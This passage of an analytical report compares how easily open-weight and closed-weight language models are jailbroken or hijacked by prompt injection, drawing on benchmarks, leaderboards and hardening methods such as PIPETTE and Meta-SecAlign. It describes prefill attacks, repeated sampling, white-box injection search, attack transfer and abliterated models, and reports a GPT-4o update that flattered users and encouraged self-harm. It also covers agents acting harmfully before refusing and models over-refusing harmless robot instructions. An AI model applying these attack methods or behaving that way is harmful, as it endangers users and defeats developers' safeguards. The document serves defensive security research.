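Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models falls from 21 points to 5 on the converted prompts, from 27 to 4 on the hand-written poems, and from 17 to about 9 in Wang and colleagues' test. Most of the closed-weight advantage in the poetry study therefore came from two companies' models. This doesn't show that access has no effect, because removing the best performers from the better group shrinks any gap. But a buyer who chose a closed-weight model from Google or Mistral in 2025 because they expected closed-weight models to be safer would have gained little or no safety from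 that choice.

Anthropic is the best example of a company whose models perform similarly. Conley and Chang tested five Claude models of three sizes and two generations, and all five had results between 11% and 16% under multi-turn attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average in Wang and colleagues' test, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 10.0% in PromptArmor's. These tests used different attacks, scorers and tasks, so Anthropic's results probably don't depend on one benchmark.

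Comparisons among open-weight models also support this view. Of the eight tested in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, three of the four weakest came from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose technical reports did not acknowledge safety or security. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft described steps to make malicious retraining harder, and their models were among the four strongest. Meta was an exception, as it described such steps too but its Llama 3.3 was the second weakest. A technical report is also a crude measure of what a company did. But all eight models had public weights, so access cannot explain differences of up to 67 points between them.

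In July 2026, FAR.AI compared how well closed-weight systems resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how the researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four systems. They then estimated what an attacker using these methods would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost an estimated $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok.

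This leaderboard is good evidence that developers differ, but weaker evidence that their models do. FAR.AI tested complete systems, including their outer safeguards, and credits the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Even a careful open-weight developer may therefore be unable to close some of the gap between Claude and Grok. If so, access to the weights would still matter, because it limits what a good developer can do.

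The main weakness in the view is that companies change. PromptArmor's results include successive models from several developers:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

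PromptArmor gives margins of error of up to about seven points, so Z.ai's small improvement could be chance. The changes at xAI and OpenAI are much too large to be chance, and Moonshot's later model was almost certainly worse. Someone who judged xAI by Grok 4.5 would have expected almost every attack on Grok 4.7 to succeed, but only a third did.

Google's models changed even more. In the poetry study, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with every hand-written poem, and Gemini 3 Pro was the second weakest of Cisco's 15 closed-weight models. By late 2026, Gemini 4 models had the two lowest scores in FrontierBreach. These tests measure different things, so Google's models may always have resisted injections better than jailbreaks. But they also went from last to first in Gray Swan's injection tests, so real improvement seems more likely.

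Vulnerability can vary a lot even within a single model. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks, a change of 45 points in its score. No other company's model in Conley and Chang's study was that far from Grok's score with reasoning on. So the company's name seems to matter because it reflects the work done on a particular model at a particular time. It predicts vulnerability well when that work is steady, as at Anthropic, and badly when the company is catching up or has other priorities.

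A company's rank can also depend on who is attacking. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in more than 50 simulated environments, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. They compared indirect prompt injections, some placed in the agent's own tools, with attacks by the user. Agents built with Google's framework were the most vulnerable to injections, at 55.7%. When the user was the attacker, the OpenClaw agent did worst, at 59.6%, when it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

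Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-weight models are more susceptible to direct misuse, and that closed-weight models are much better aligned against it. This supports the view that access to the weights matters, but only for one kind of attack. The software around the model can also affect the results. Agents using OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful action and refused afterwards. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because those frameworks request several actions at once. A developer could therefore train a model well and still get a bad score because of the framework.

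### Open-weight and closed-weight models from the same company

OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and Google each make both open-weight and closed-weight models. Comparing an open-weight and a closed-weight model from the same company removes many of the differences between companies, such as their budgets and general attitude to safety. This comparison is the fairest test in this literature of whether the developer matters more than access to the weights. If the developer matters much more, the two models in each pair should have similar scores.

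| Company | Test | Open-weight | Closed-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hand-written poems | gpt-oss-120b 50%, gpt-oss-20b 65% | GPT-5 10%, GPT-5 mini 5%, GPT-5 nano 0% |
| OpenAI | Converted prompts | gpt-oss-120b 9%, gpt-oss-20b 23% | GPT-5 6%, GPT-5 mini 4%, GPT-5 nano 1% |
| OpenAI | Cisco, several turns | gpt-oss-20b 40% | GPT-5.2 24%, GPT-5.4 25% |
| Mistral | Hand-written poems | Mistral Large 85%, Mistral Small 80% | Magistral Medium 95% |
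| Mistral | Converted prompts | Mistral Large 69%, Mistral Small 65% | Magistral Medium 77% |
| Alibaba | Hand-written poems | Qwen3-32B 70% | Qwen3-Max 90% |
| Alibaba | Converted prompts | Qwen3-32B 69% | Qwen3-Max 55% |
| Alibaba | OpenRT, text attacks | Qwen3-Next 42%, Qwen3-235B 49% | Qwen3-Max 38% |
| Google | Cisco, several turns | Gemma 3 1B 26% | Gemini 3 Pro 73% |

Mistral's results fit this view well. All three of its models were easy to mislead, and Magistral Medium, the closed-weight one, was slightly the worst. Even when the same harmful prompts were written in plain prose, all three complied more than 20% of the time, compared with an average of 8% for the 25 models. Keeping Magistral Medium's weights private does not seem to have made it safer.

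Alibaba's closed-weight Qwen3-Max did worse than the open-weight Qwen3-32B on the hand-written poems but better on the converted prompts. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from 1,200 prompts rather than 20. Qwen3-Max also did better than both open-weight Qwen models in Wang and colleagues' test, though it led one of them by only 4 points. Alibaba's closed-weight model was probably somewhat harder to mislead, but the difference is small compared with the differences between companies.

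OpenAI's results are the strongest evidence against the view that the developer matters more than access to the weights. On the hand-written poems, attacks succeeded an average of 58% of the time against its two open-weight gpt-oss models and 5% against its three closed-weight GPT-5 models. This gap of more than 50 points is about twice the average gap between open-weight and closed-weight models in the same experiment, and it is much too large to be chance, even with so few poems.

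gpt-oss did better in the larger experiment. Verse raised the success rate against gpt-oss-120b only to 9%, lower than for any other open-weight model and slightly lower than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the plain prompts, gpt-oss-120b complied just 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5. OpenAI evidently trained its open-weight models to refuse, and that training works well against undisguised requests. This is consistent with the US evaluation that tested DeepSeek beside American models, including gpt-oss. It is also consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which gpt-oss-20b refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of the time, according to *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. But the training gave much less protection against skilfully disguised requests, and gpt-oss-20b also did much worse than OpenAI's closed-weight models over several turns.

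One explanation is that OpenAI put more work into making GPT-5 resist attacks. Another is that GPT-5's result partly reflects safeguards that OpenAI may run around the model, since Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's standard interface and default safety settings. They also used gpt-oss-120b as one of their three judges, so it helped judge its own answers. If this had any effect, it probably made gpt-oss-120b look more resistant than it was, though the other two judges could outvote it.

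Google's two models show the opposite pattern. Attacks succeeded almost three times as often against closed-weight Gemini 3 Pro as against open-weight Gemma 3 1B. The scores come from separate Cisco studies, but correcting the most likely error in comparing them would widen the gap. If Conley and Chang counted several attacks in each conversation, Gemini's rate per conversation would be even higher than 73%. The bigger problem is that Gemma 3 1B has only about a billion parameters. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes resist disguised requests because they don't understand what the attacker is asking for. If Gemma was too weak to follow a long manipulative conversation or to write a useful answer, its good score is weak evidence about Google's safety training.

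The models in each pair differ in more than access. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025, so the poetry results compare models of similar age, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's size. Cisco compares gpt-oss-20b with newer OpenAI models. Mistral Large dates from November 2024, while Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained to reason before answering, dates from June 2025. Alibaba's Max models are its largest. Companies often keep their largest and most valuable models private, so differences between one company's open and closed models can partly reflect size.

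The scores also don't show why OpenAI's models differ. The gap is partly an effect of releasing the weights if OpenAI trained gpt-oss less thoroughly because it expected downloaders to add filters, but not if gpt-oss was just a smaller project.

The pairs support a modest version of the view. Releasing weights does not shift every company's models in the same direction, and at Mistral and Alibaba, the open-weight and closed-weight models resemble each other more than they resemble OpenAI's. But the pairs are evidence against the stronger claim that access hardly matters once one knows the developer. Anyone judging gpt-oss by GPT-5's record would have expected about one poem in 20 to work, but more than half did.

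## What publication gives attackers and defenders

One view is that publishing a model's weights helps attackers, because anyone with the files can study them, control how the model runs, and keep using them after the developer finds a fault. The opposing view is that publication helps defenders, because many more people can find and repair faults. The gap between gpt-oss and GPT-5 doesn't show the effect of publication, because OpenAI never released the same model in both open and closed form.

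Publication clearly helps attackers who run the model themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps attacks on somebody else's system, and a lot depends on what that system's operator does.

### Attackers who run the model themselves

Someone who wants help that a hosted model would refuse can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes filters as valuable to release alongside open-weight models but trivial for users to disable. How much attackers gain from this depends on how much the filters were blocking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them. Z.ai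 can put safeguards around the copy it hosts, but someone running the model privately for tasks like these would face neither those safeguards nor refusals from the model.

Someone who runs a model privately can also make unlimited attempts without being monitored. Answers are partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed later, and the user can adjust the randomness. If a model complied with a request 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in 115 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^115, or about 69%. A customer of a closed service could do this too, but the provider might notice 115 copies of a dangerous request and close the account.

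People who run a model can also write the first words of its answer themselves, which is known as prefilling. Normally the model draws each word from

P(next word | request, answer so far)

and the answer so far consists of its own words. With prefilling, the attacker supplies the beginning and the model continues from there. This can work well because safety training often makes a model likely to refuse at the start of its answer, but does less to make it change course later. Suppose a model opens with agreement only 1% of the time, but goes on to help in 90% of the cases where it has agreed. Without prefilling it helps 0.9% of the time. If an attacker supplies the agreement, it might help 90% of the time, with exactly the same weights.

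In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe the study as the largest on the subject. For each request, they made 115 attempts with a prefill, using five versions of each of 23 styles, and 115 with the plain request for comparison. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated the answer as harmful enough.

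With all 115 attempts, prefilling got harmful answers to nearly every request from five of the six large recent models that the study compares most closely. The exception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking, answered 75%. Repeating the plain request was much less effective against most of the six, although DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% that way. An attacker who used only the most effective prefilling style, with five attempts per request, would have succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7 and over 90% against four of the others.

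A good record of refusing plain requests gave models little protection against prefilling. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was among the models that refused most often, but it was about as vulnerable to prefilling as DeepSeek-R1. gpt-oss-120b answered only 25% of requests when the prefill came at the start of its reasoning, but at least 99% when the attack made it skip the reasoning. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of maths problems by between 10 and 54 points, depending on the style of prefill. A prefill tailored to gpt-oss succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered the maths score by only about 5 points.

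These figures compare prefilling with asking plainly, so they don't measure how much attackers gain from having the weights. An attacker who couldn't prefill would try a jailbreak instead. The strongest automated jailbreak in Wang and colleagues' tests succeeded every time against 18 of 20 models, six of them closed-weight, so prefilling may often be an easier way to get help that was available anyway. Struppek and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful if the harmful detail appeared in the model's reasoning, even if the model then refused. That makes sense for a private copy, whose user can read the reasoning, but a hosted service can hide it.

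Struppek and colleagues note that several providers of closed-weight models also support prefilling through their programming interfaces, but they tested no closed-weight models, so their study can't show how those would respond to it. Closed services often let customers adjust the randomness too. Some let customers retrain a model through the service, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research that used this to get harmful behaviour out of closed-weight models. But closed services don't give customers the weights, or a way to use them without the provider's knowledge. The provider can also withdraw prefilling if people abuse it, but nobody can withdraw it from a copy of a model on someone else's computer.

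Better training against prefilling would do little to stop a determined private user, who can get an "abliterated" copy of the model, with its refusals removed. Three abliterated models answered between 78% and 98% of the requests when each request was tried five times without a prefill. The original models answered roughly as many when the results from all the prefills were combined.

### Attackers who target someone else's system

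Most of these advantages disappear when the attacker and the user are different people. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can't write the start of the victim's answer, change the victim's settings or switch off the victim's filters. Publication helps such attackers only if the victim runs the published weights, or if attacks developed on those weights also work on the victim's model. For example, if attackers know which open-weight model a hospital's agent runs on, they can download it, try hundreds of versions of an injection in private, and send the hospital only the best one.

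Attackers can also use the weights to guide their search by calculating how a small change in the hidden text would affect the probability of the answer they want. Without the weights, they have to make the change and see what happens.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested a white-box search of this kind on Meta's Llama models. A version of Llama 3.3 70B that they had trained to resist injections followed the injected instruction in 0.5% of cases under fixed attacks and 47.1% under the white-box search. For the original model, the figures were 95.7% and 98.1%. White-box access made much more difference against the trained model than against the original, which already followed the injected instruction in nearly every case.

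The 47-point rise is the difference between fixed attacks and a search that adapts to the model, so not all of it comes from seeing the weights. Attackers can adapt without the weights. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a search that observed only an agent's actions, and it hijacked an unmodified gpt-oss-20b in 37 of 40 test tasks. Measuring the effect of white-box access fairly would require running searches with and without the weights on the same model with the same budget, which neither study does.

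The advantage may also be smaller against agents. The white-box search attacked single answers, whereas an agent alternates between writing text and using tools. Search methods designed for single answers therefore don't directly apply to agents, as He and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the user's request and the format in which the model received it. Someone attacking a hospital would probably have to guess the request.

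### Transfer to closed-weight models

Attackers' advantage could extend to closed models if attacks developed on an open-weight model also work on them. Attackers could develop the attacks in private, then try only a short list on the closed model. If each attack had a 15% chance of transferring, independently of the others, an attacker who tried ten would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 10%.

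*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models, depending on the model. The attacks came from a month-long Gray Swan competition in which people made more than two million attempts to get agents to break their operators' rules. But these rates are for transfer between models in general, not specifically from open-weight models to closed-weight ones.

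In reruns of attacks from Gray Swan's later injection competition, those that had broken the open-weight Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had broken Opus often worked on the other models.

Whether an attack transfers from one model to another therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the first model was to break. If this is right, publishing an easily misled model does little harm to the best-defended closed models. The danger could grow as open-weight models improve, because attackers who practise on them will have to find better attacks.

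People wrote the attacks in both competitions, mostly without using a model's weights, so the results don't show how often attacks from a white-box search would transfer. That rate matters most for the claim that publication endangers closed models. Transfer might also be higher between closely related models such as gpt-oss and GPT-5, if OpenAI trained them in similar ways, but neither competition tested that pair.

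### Patching and recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which in early 2026 was downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

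Developers can't recall published weights, and this matters most for jailbreaks, because someone who wants to jailbreak a model will keep whichever version is easiest to break. With prompt injections and false premises, the person running the model usually wants it to work properly, so the problem is getting the corrected version to them. A hospital worried about injections, for example, has good reason to install it.

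A developer that can patch its model won't necessarily do it well or in time. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed-weight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. A central update can also spread a mistake to users, as the GPT-4o update did. An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using the version it has tested until it is satisfied with a new one.

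### The industry's case for openness

The best-known argument that publication helps defenders is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It started with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail too, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If a model is open, many teams can look for its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software.

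The letter also argues that people who defend computer systems need AI models as capable as those of the attackers. Supporters often cite the case of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Nvidia said that closed AI services couldn't tell the investigators from the attackers and blocked part of their work. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions. This is a benefit of open weights, but it isn't evidence that GLM-5.2 is hard to mislead. The model may have been useful to the investigators partly because it refuses few requests.

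The comparison with open-source software also has limits. A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines, change them and check the result, but nobody can pick out the few numbers, among billions, that make a model follow instructions in a web page. Developers usually respond by training the model further, and testers can check the effects only on a sample of inputs.

Many signatories publish open-weight models or sell the hardware that runs them, just as Anthropic, which disagrees with them, sells access to closed models. The letter contains no measurements. What defenders have achieved with published weights is a better test of its argument.

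### Hardened models

Chen and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, train models to ignore injected instructions. Each training example contains a user's request and some data with an unrelated instruction inserted. Training raises the probability that the model answers the request relative to the probability that it follows the inserted instruction.

An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the input, so models learned to ignore whatever came last, which was sometimes the user's real request. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email and banking, a 70B model trained this way completed only 6% of ordinary tasks, and it was hard to hijack mainly because it did so little. The new version varies the position of the inserted instruction and uses the model's own answers as training examples. A model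 trained with it completed 84.5% of the tasks.

Against fixed attacks, the new method cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9% for the 70B model, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5 and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The closed-weight figures are only a rough guide, since those models may have had extra safeguards. The method also works on other companies' models, cutting the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2%.

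Hardening worked less well against adaptive attacks. Besides the 47% result under white-box search, participants in Gray Swan's competition broke Meta's hardened 70B model more often than any model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection "is not solved".

He et al., from universities in Canada, China and Sweden, found that training a model on attacks from a more successful tool can protect it less than training on attacks from a weaker one. They used two automated tools to collect successful injections against Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, then retrained the model on each collection. The first tool succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and the second on 33%. After training on the first tool's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 after training on the second's. The likely reason is that the tools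 kept rewording a few tricks. A large community of testers may therefore add little if they keep finding the same weakness.

PIPETTE, their own system, rewards variety. It keeps a growing dictionary of attack strategies, and for each new attack it gives the attacking model a bonus of

bonus = success × (1 − share of the strategy that the dictionary already explains)

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A new trick that works earns close to 1, and a reworded old one earns almost nothing.

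PIPETTE trains the agent to check two things before it acts: whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It also scores each word or word fragment the agent writes during an attack. The score compares how probable the word would be if the agent were told to ignore the injected instructions with how probable it would be if the agent were told to obey them. Training then favours words that fit the command to ignore them. This requires computing exact probabilities and adjusting the weights, so outsiders could not do it to a closed model through an ordinary service.

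The next table shows how often two adaptive searches hijacked the agents. Both rewrote their injections after each failure, with up to about 250 attempts per task. SecOPD is another published training method.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
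| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's own training | 50% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The gpt-oss result is the best evidence for the defenders' view. OpenAI had already trained this model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, but the genetic search still hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks. University researchers hardened the agent and cut that to four. When nobody was attacking it, the hardened agent completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, almost the same as the original's 50.5%, so its resistance didn't come from failing more tasks overall.

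A result of four out of 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24%. The tasks were hard to defend, since simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. But the model that wrote the attacks was small, and He and colleagues say that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. They also left out white-box searches, which require access to the model's weights. Publishing the hardened weights would give attackers that access, and Meta's results suggest that this could make a large difference.

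Gray Swan may soon provide a useful comparison on a much weaker model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers succeeded against the original model 94.3% of the time on an injection benchmark. On 2 December 2026, Gray Swan announced results on the same benchmark for its own Cygnet version of the model, but gave no score. Both versions start from the same weights, so a much lower attack success rate for the Cygnet version would be good evidence that an outside company can repair a published model. The evidence would be stronger if the attacks were new, because Gray Swan also collects the attacks and runs the test.

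### Filters, and whether repairs reach users

Defenders can also put a filter around the model without changing its weights. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, but this claim doesn't show how well it would resist people trying to fool it.

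Results for two other open classifiers are mixed. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that PromptGuard cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33% to 10%, and PIGuard cut it to 3%. But PromptGuard stopped two of the attacks every time while letting another succeed 31% of the time. The classifiers also discard any document they flag, including the parts the agent needs. With PromptGuard, the agent completed the user's task in 26% of attacked cases, compared with 44% with no defence.

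He and colleagues did not test the classifiers against adaptive attacks. Attackers can download an open classifier and test attacks on it in private, so publishing one has some of the same drawbacks as publishing the model it protects.

Even a good repair helps only if people install it. Meta's hardened models are free to download, licensed for commercial use and no slower than the originals, but a hospital would have to know that they exist and choose them over the ordinary versions. They are also based on Llama models from 2024, so a hospital that has moved to a newer model would have to go back to an older one or repeat the training itself. He and colleagues promise to release PIPETTE's code when their paper is published. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, doubts that defenders can keep up, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital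 can.

Three days after the letter, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share security tools, which could help with distribution. Google and OpenAI supported the letter but didn't join the alliance. Most of the early contributions Shivam lists are tools for use around models, such as software for monitoring agents and a safer file format, rather than models retrained to resist attack.

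A closed provider that adopted PIPETTE's method could protect all its customers at once, so some of the benefit of research on open-weight models may reach closed models first. Hardened weights and filters won't stop people who jailbreak their own copies, since they can keep the original weights and leave the filters off. For a hospital worried about prompt injection, publication could be a net benefit, but only if the hospital installs the hardened version and that version still resists attackers who have also downloaded it.

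## Separating access from model size, release date and developer

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the decision-making part of a hospital robot. Given harmful instructions, the median open-weight model broke medical ethics 72.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the median closed-weight model. This gap is a concern for hospitals, which often have to keep patient data on their own machines and so have a reason to choose open-weight models.

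Few studies in this area have found a wider gap between open-weight and closed models. But the two groups came mostly from different developers and probably also differed in size and release date, so the gap doesn't show how releasing the weights affected vulnerability to misleading inputs.

### A hospital robot and 72 models

Nakao and Takemoto had two OpenAI models write 270 instructions for the robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or push a patient out of bed. Each model under test received one of these instructions, a description of a simulated patient room, and a list of 11 things the robot could do, and then either refused or sent commands to the robot. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

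Most of these instructions are openly harmful, so a model that obeys them has failed to refuse but has not been misled. Some were less obviously harmful, such as one to raise the oxygen supply on a life support machine, and models tended to follow these more often than orders to steal or destroy things. Nakao and Takemoto leave jailbreaks to future work and say it is an open question whether the closed-weight models would keep their advantage under attack.

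Closed-weight models did not get their good scores by refusing everything. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction into a harmless one of similar length, and the 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of the harmless versions. Models that were safer on the harmful instructions were not noticeably more likely to refuse the harmless ones. Exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 46.3% of the harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5%.

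The study is more useful for its analysis of size and age. Newer models were safer, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate across all 72 models. The correlation was −0.40 among closed-weight models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. Age probably explains part of the gap, since all the Claude models belong to the Claude 4 generation or later, while Meta's Llama models date from 2024. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because the trend line for closed-weight models was lower at every release date. Larger open-weight models were also safer than smaller ones, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.36.

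Nakao and Takemoto then put size and date into one regression on 45 open-weight models, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed. A model one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13.0 points lower. In their introduction, they promise to separate out the effect of being closed-weight too, but they leave access out of the regression because the developers of the closed-weight models don't publish the models' sizes. The study therefore doesn't adjust the 49-point gap for size or date.

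Size and release date could explain the gap only if the typical closed-weight model is larger and newer than nearly all of the open-weight ones. The regression gives 69.2% for an open-weight model of average size and age. For a model two standard deviations larger and two standard deviations newer, it gives 69.2 − 2 × 10.5 − 2 × 13.0 = 22.2%, which is close to the closed-weight median. Outsiders can check the closed-weight models' release dates but not their sizes.

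### Confounders and mediators

Differences between developers can create a gap between open-weight and closed models, just as differences in size and age can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break careful developers' models 10% of the time and other developers' models 60% of the time, and that access has no effect.

| | Closed-weight models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 8 models, all at 10% | 2 models, all at 10% |
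| Other developers | 2 models, all at 60% | 8 models, all at 60% |
| Average | 20% | 50% |

The closed-weight average is (8 × 10 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 20%, and the open-weight average is (2 × 10 + 8 × 60) / 10 = 50%. Closed-weight models therefore look 30 points better on average, but comparing within each row correctly shows no difference. Carefulness is a confounder in this example, and comparing equally careful models adjusts for it.

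In practice, it is hard to sort developers into rows by how careful they are, because nobody publishes a list of careful developers and compiling one from attack success rates would be circular.

Adjusting for too much causes the opposite error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers would break a company's model 20% of the time if the company trained it for private use. Because the company plans to publish the weights, it does less robustness training and expects downloaders to add their own protection, which raises the figure to 35%. Many downloaders then run the model without filters, which raises it to 45%. Publication has increased the attack success rate by 25 percentage points in total. An analyst who compares this model only with private models that had the same amount of robustness training will find a difference of 10 points. The reduced training is a mediator, so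 adjusting for it removes the other 15 points from the estimate.

Some evidence suggests that companies make choices of this kind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes differences in robustness between recent systems partly to companies' decisions about which ones get the most advanced defences. If a company saves its best defences for the products it hosts, investment is a mediator. If a start-up can't afford much robustness training for any model and publishes its weights to attract attention, low investment is a confounder. An outsider who sees only that each company invested little in its open-weight model can't tell the two cases apart.

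Size can also be a mediator. A company that wants people to run its model on their own laptops has to make it small, so the model's size is partly a result of the plan to release the weights.

Whether to adjust for model size, release date and developer depends on who is asking. A developer with a finished model has already fixed its size and training, so it only needs to know what will happen after the weights are released. A legislature deciding whether to allow open-weight release should also count what developers would have done differently if they had known their models would stay private.

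### Size and capability

Comparing models from one family is the best way to study the effect of size, since they usually share a developer and have similar training. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a good pair because it released them together. In 2026, Cisco attacked both without any outer safeguards, along with two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI had adapted to classify harmful content.

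| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |

The larger model did better in every comparison. The multi-turn percentages are all consistent with 98 conversations per model, and if that is the right number, an 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cisco concludes that size affects resistance more than the safeguard training does. But both safeguard models did worse than the standard models of the same size, and the large safeguard model scored about the same as the small standard one, so the extra training, which OpenAI did for another purpose, roughly offset a sixfold difference in size. The choice of test mattered more than either, since Cisco had earlier measured gpt-oss-20b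 at 40% under multi-turn attacks, half the rate it found this time.

Other families don't show a steady improvement with size. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, disguised harmful requests by changing or encoding their characters. These attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time against the 7B (7 billion parameter) version of DeepSeek-R1, 40.0% against the 8B, 78.5% against the 14B and 64.0% against the 32B. One billion extra parameters is unlikely to explain why the success rate halved between the 7B and 8B versions. DeepSeek made these smaller versions by further training other companies' models, so they may differ in more than size. The most resistant of the seven models tested was gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller than the 32B DeepSeek model. Attacks against it succeeded 18.5% of the time.

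Reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train chatbots, give a similar result. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three from the same series, with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. In some attacks they edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one, and the 3B model was generally the hardest to fool. In another they tried to raise a good answer's score by inserting an irrelevant sentence, which worked more often as the models got larger.

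The best-known earlier result is from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of jailbreak tests. Across six model families with sizes between 7B and 70B, it found no correlation between size and robustness within families, but robustness differed substantially between families. This contradicted earlier work suggesting that larger models were harder to attack.

Nakao and Takemoto, by contrast, found almost no difference between families of open-weight models in a regression that accounted for size and date. They call this suggestive because the regression covered only four families. Family and date are also hard to separate in their data. If all the Llama models are old and do badly, a regression can't easily show whether the cause is their age or Meta's training. The Llama models did badly even at 70B, which Nakao and Takemoto take as a sign that training matters more than size alone.

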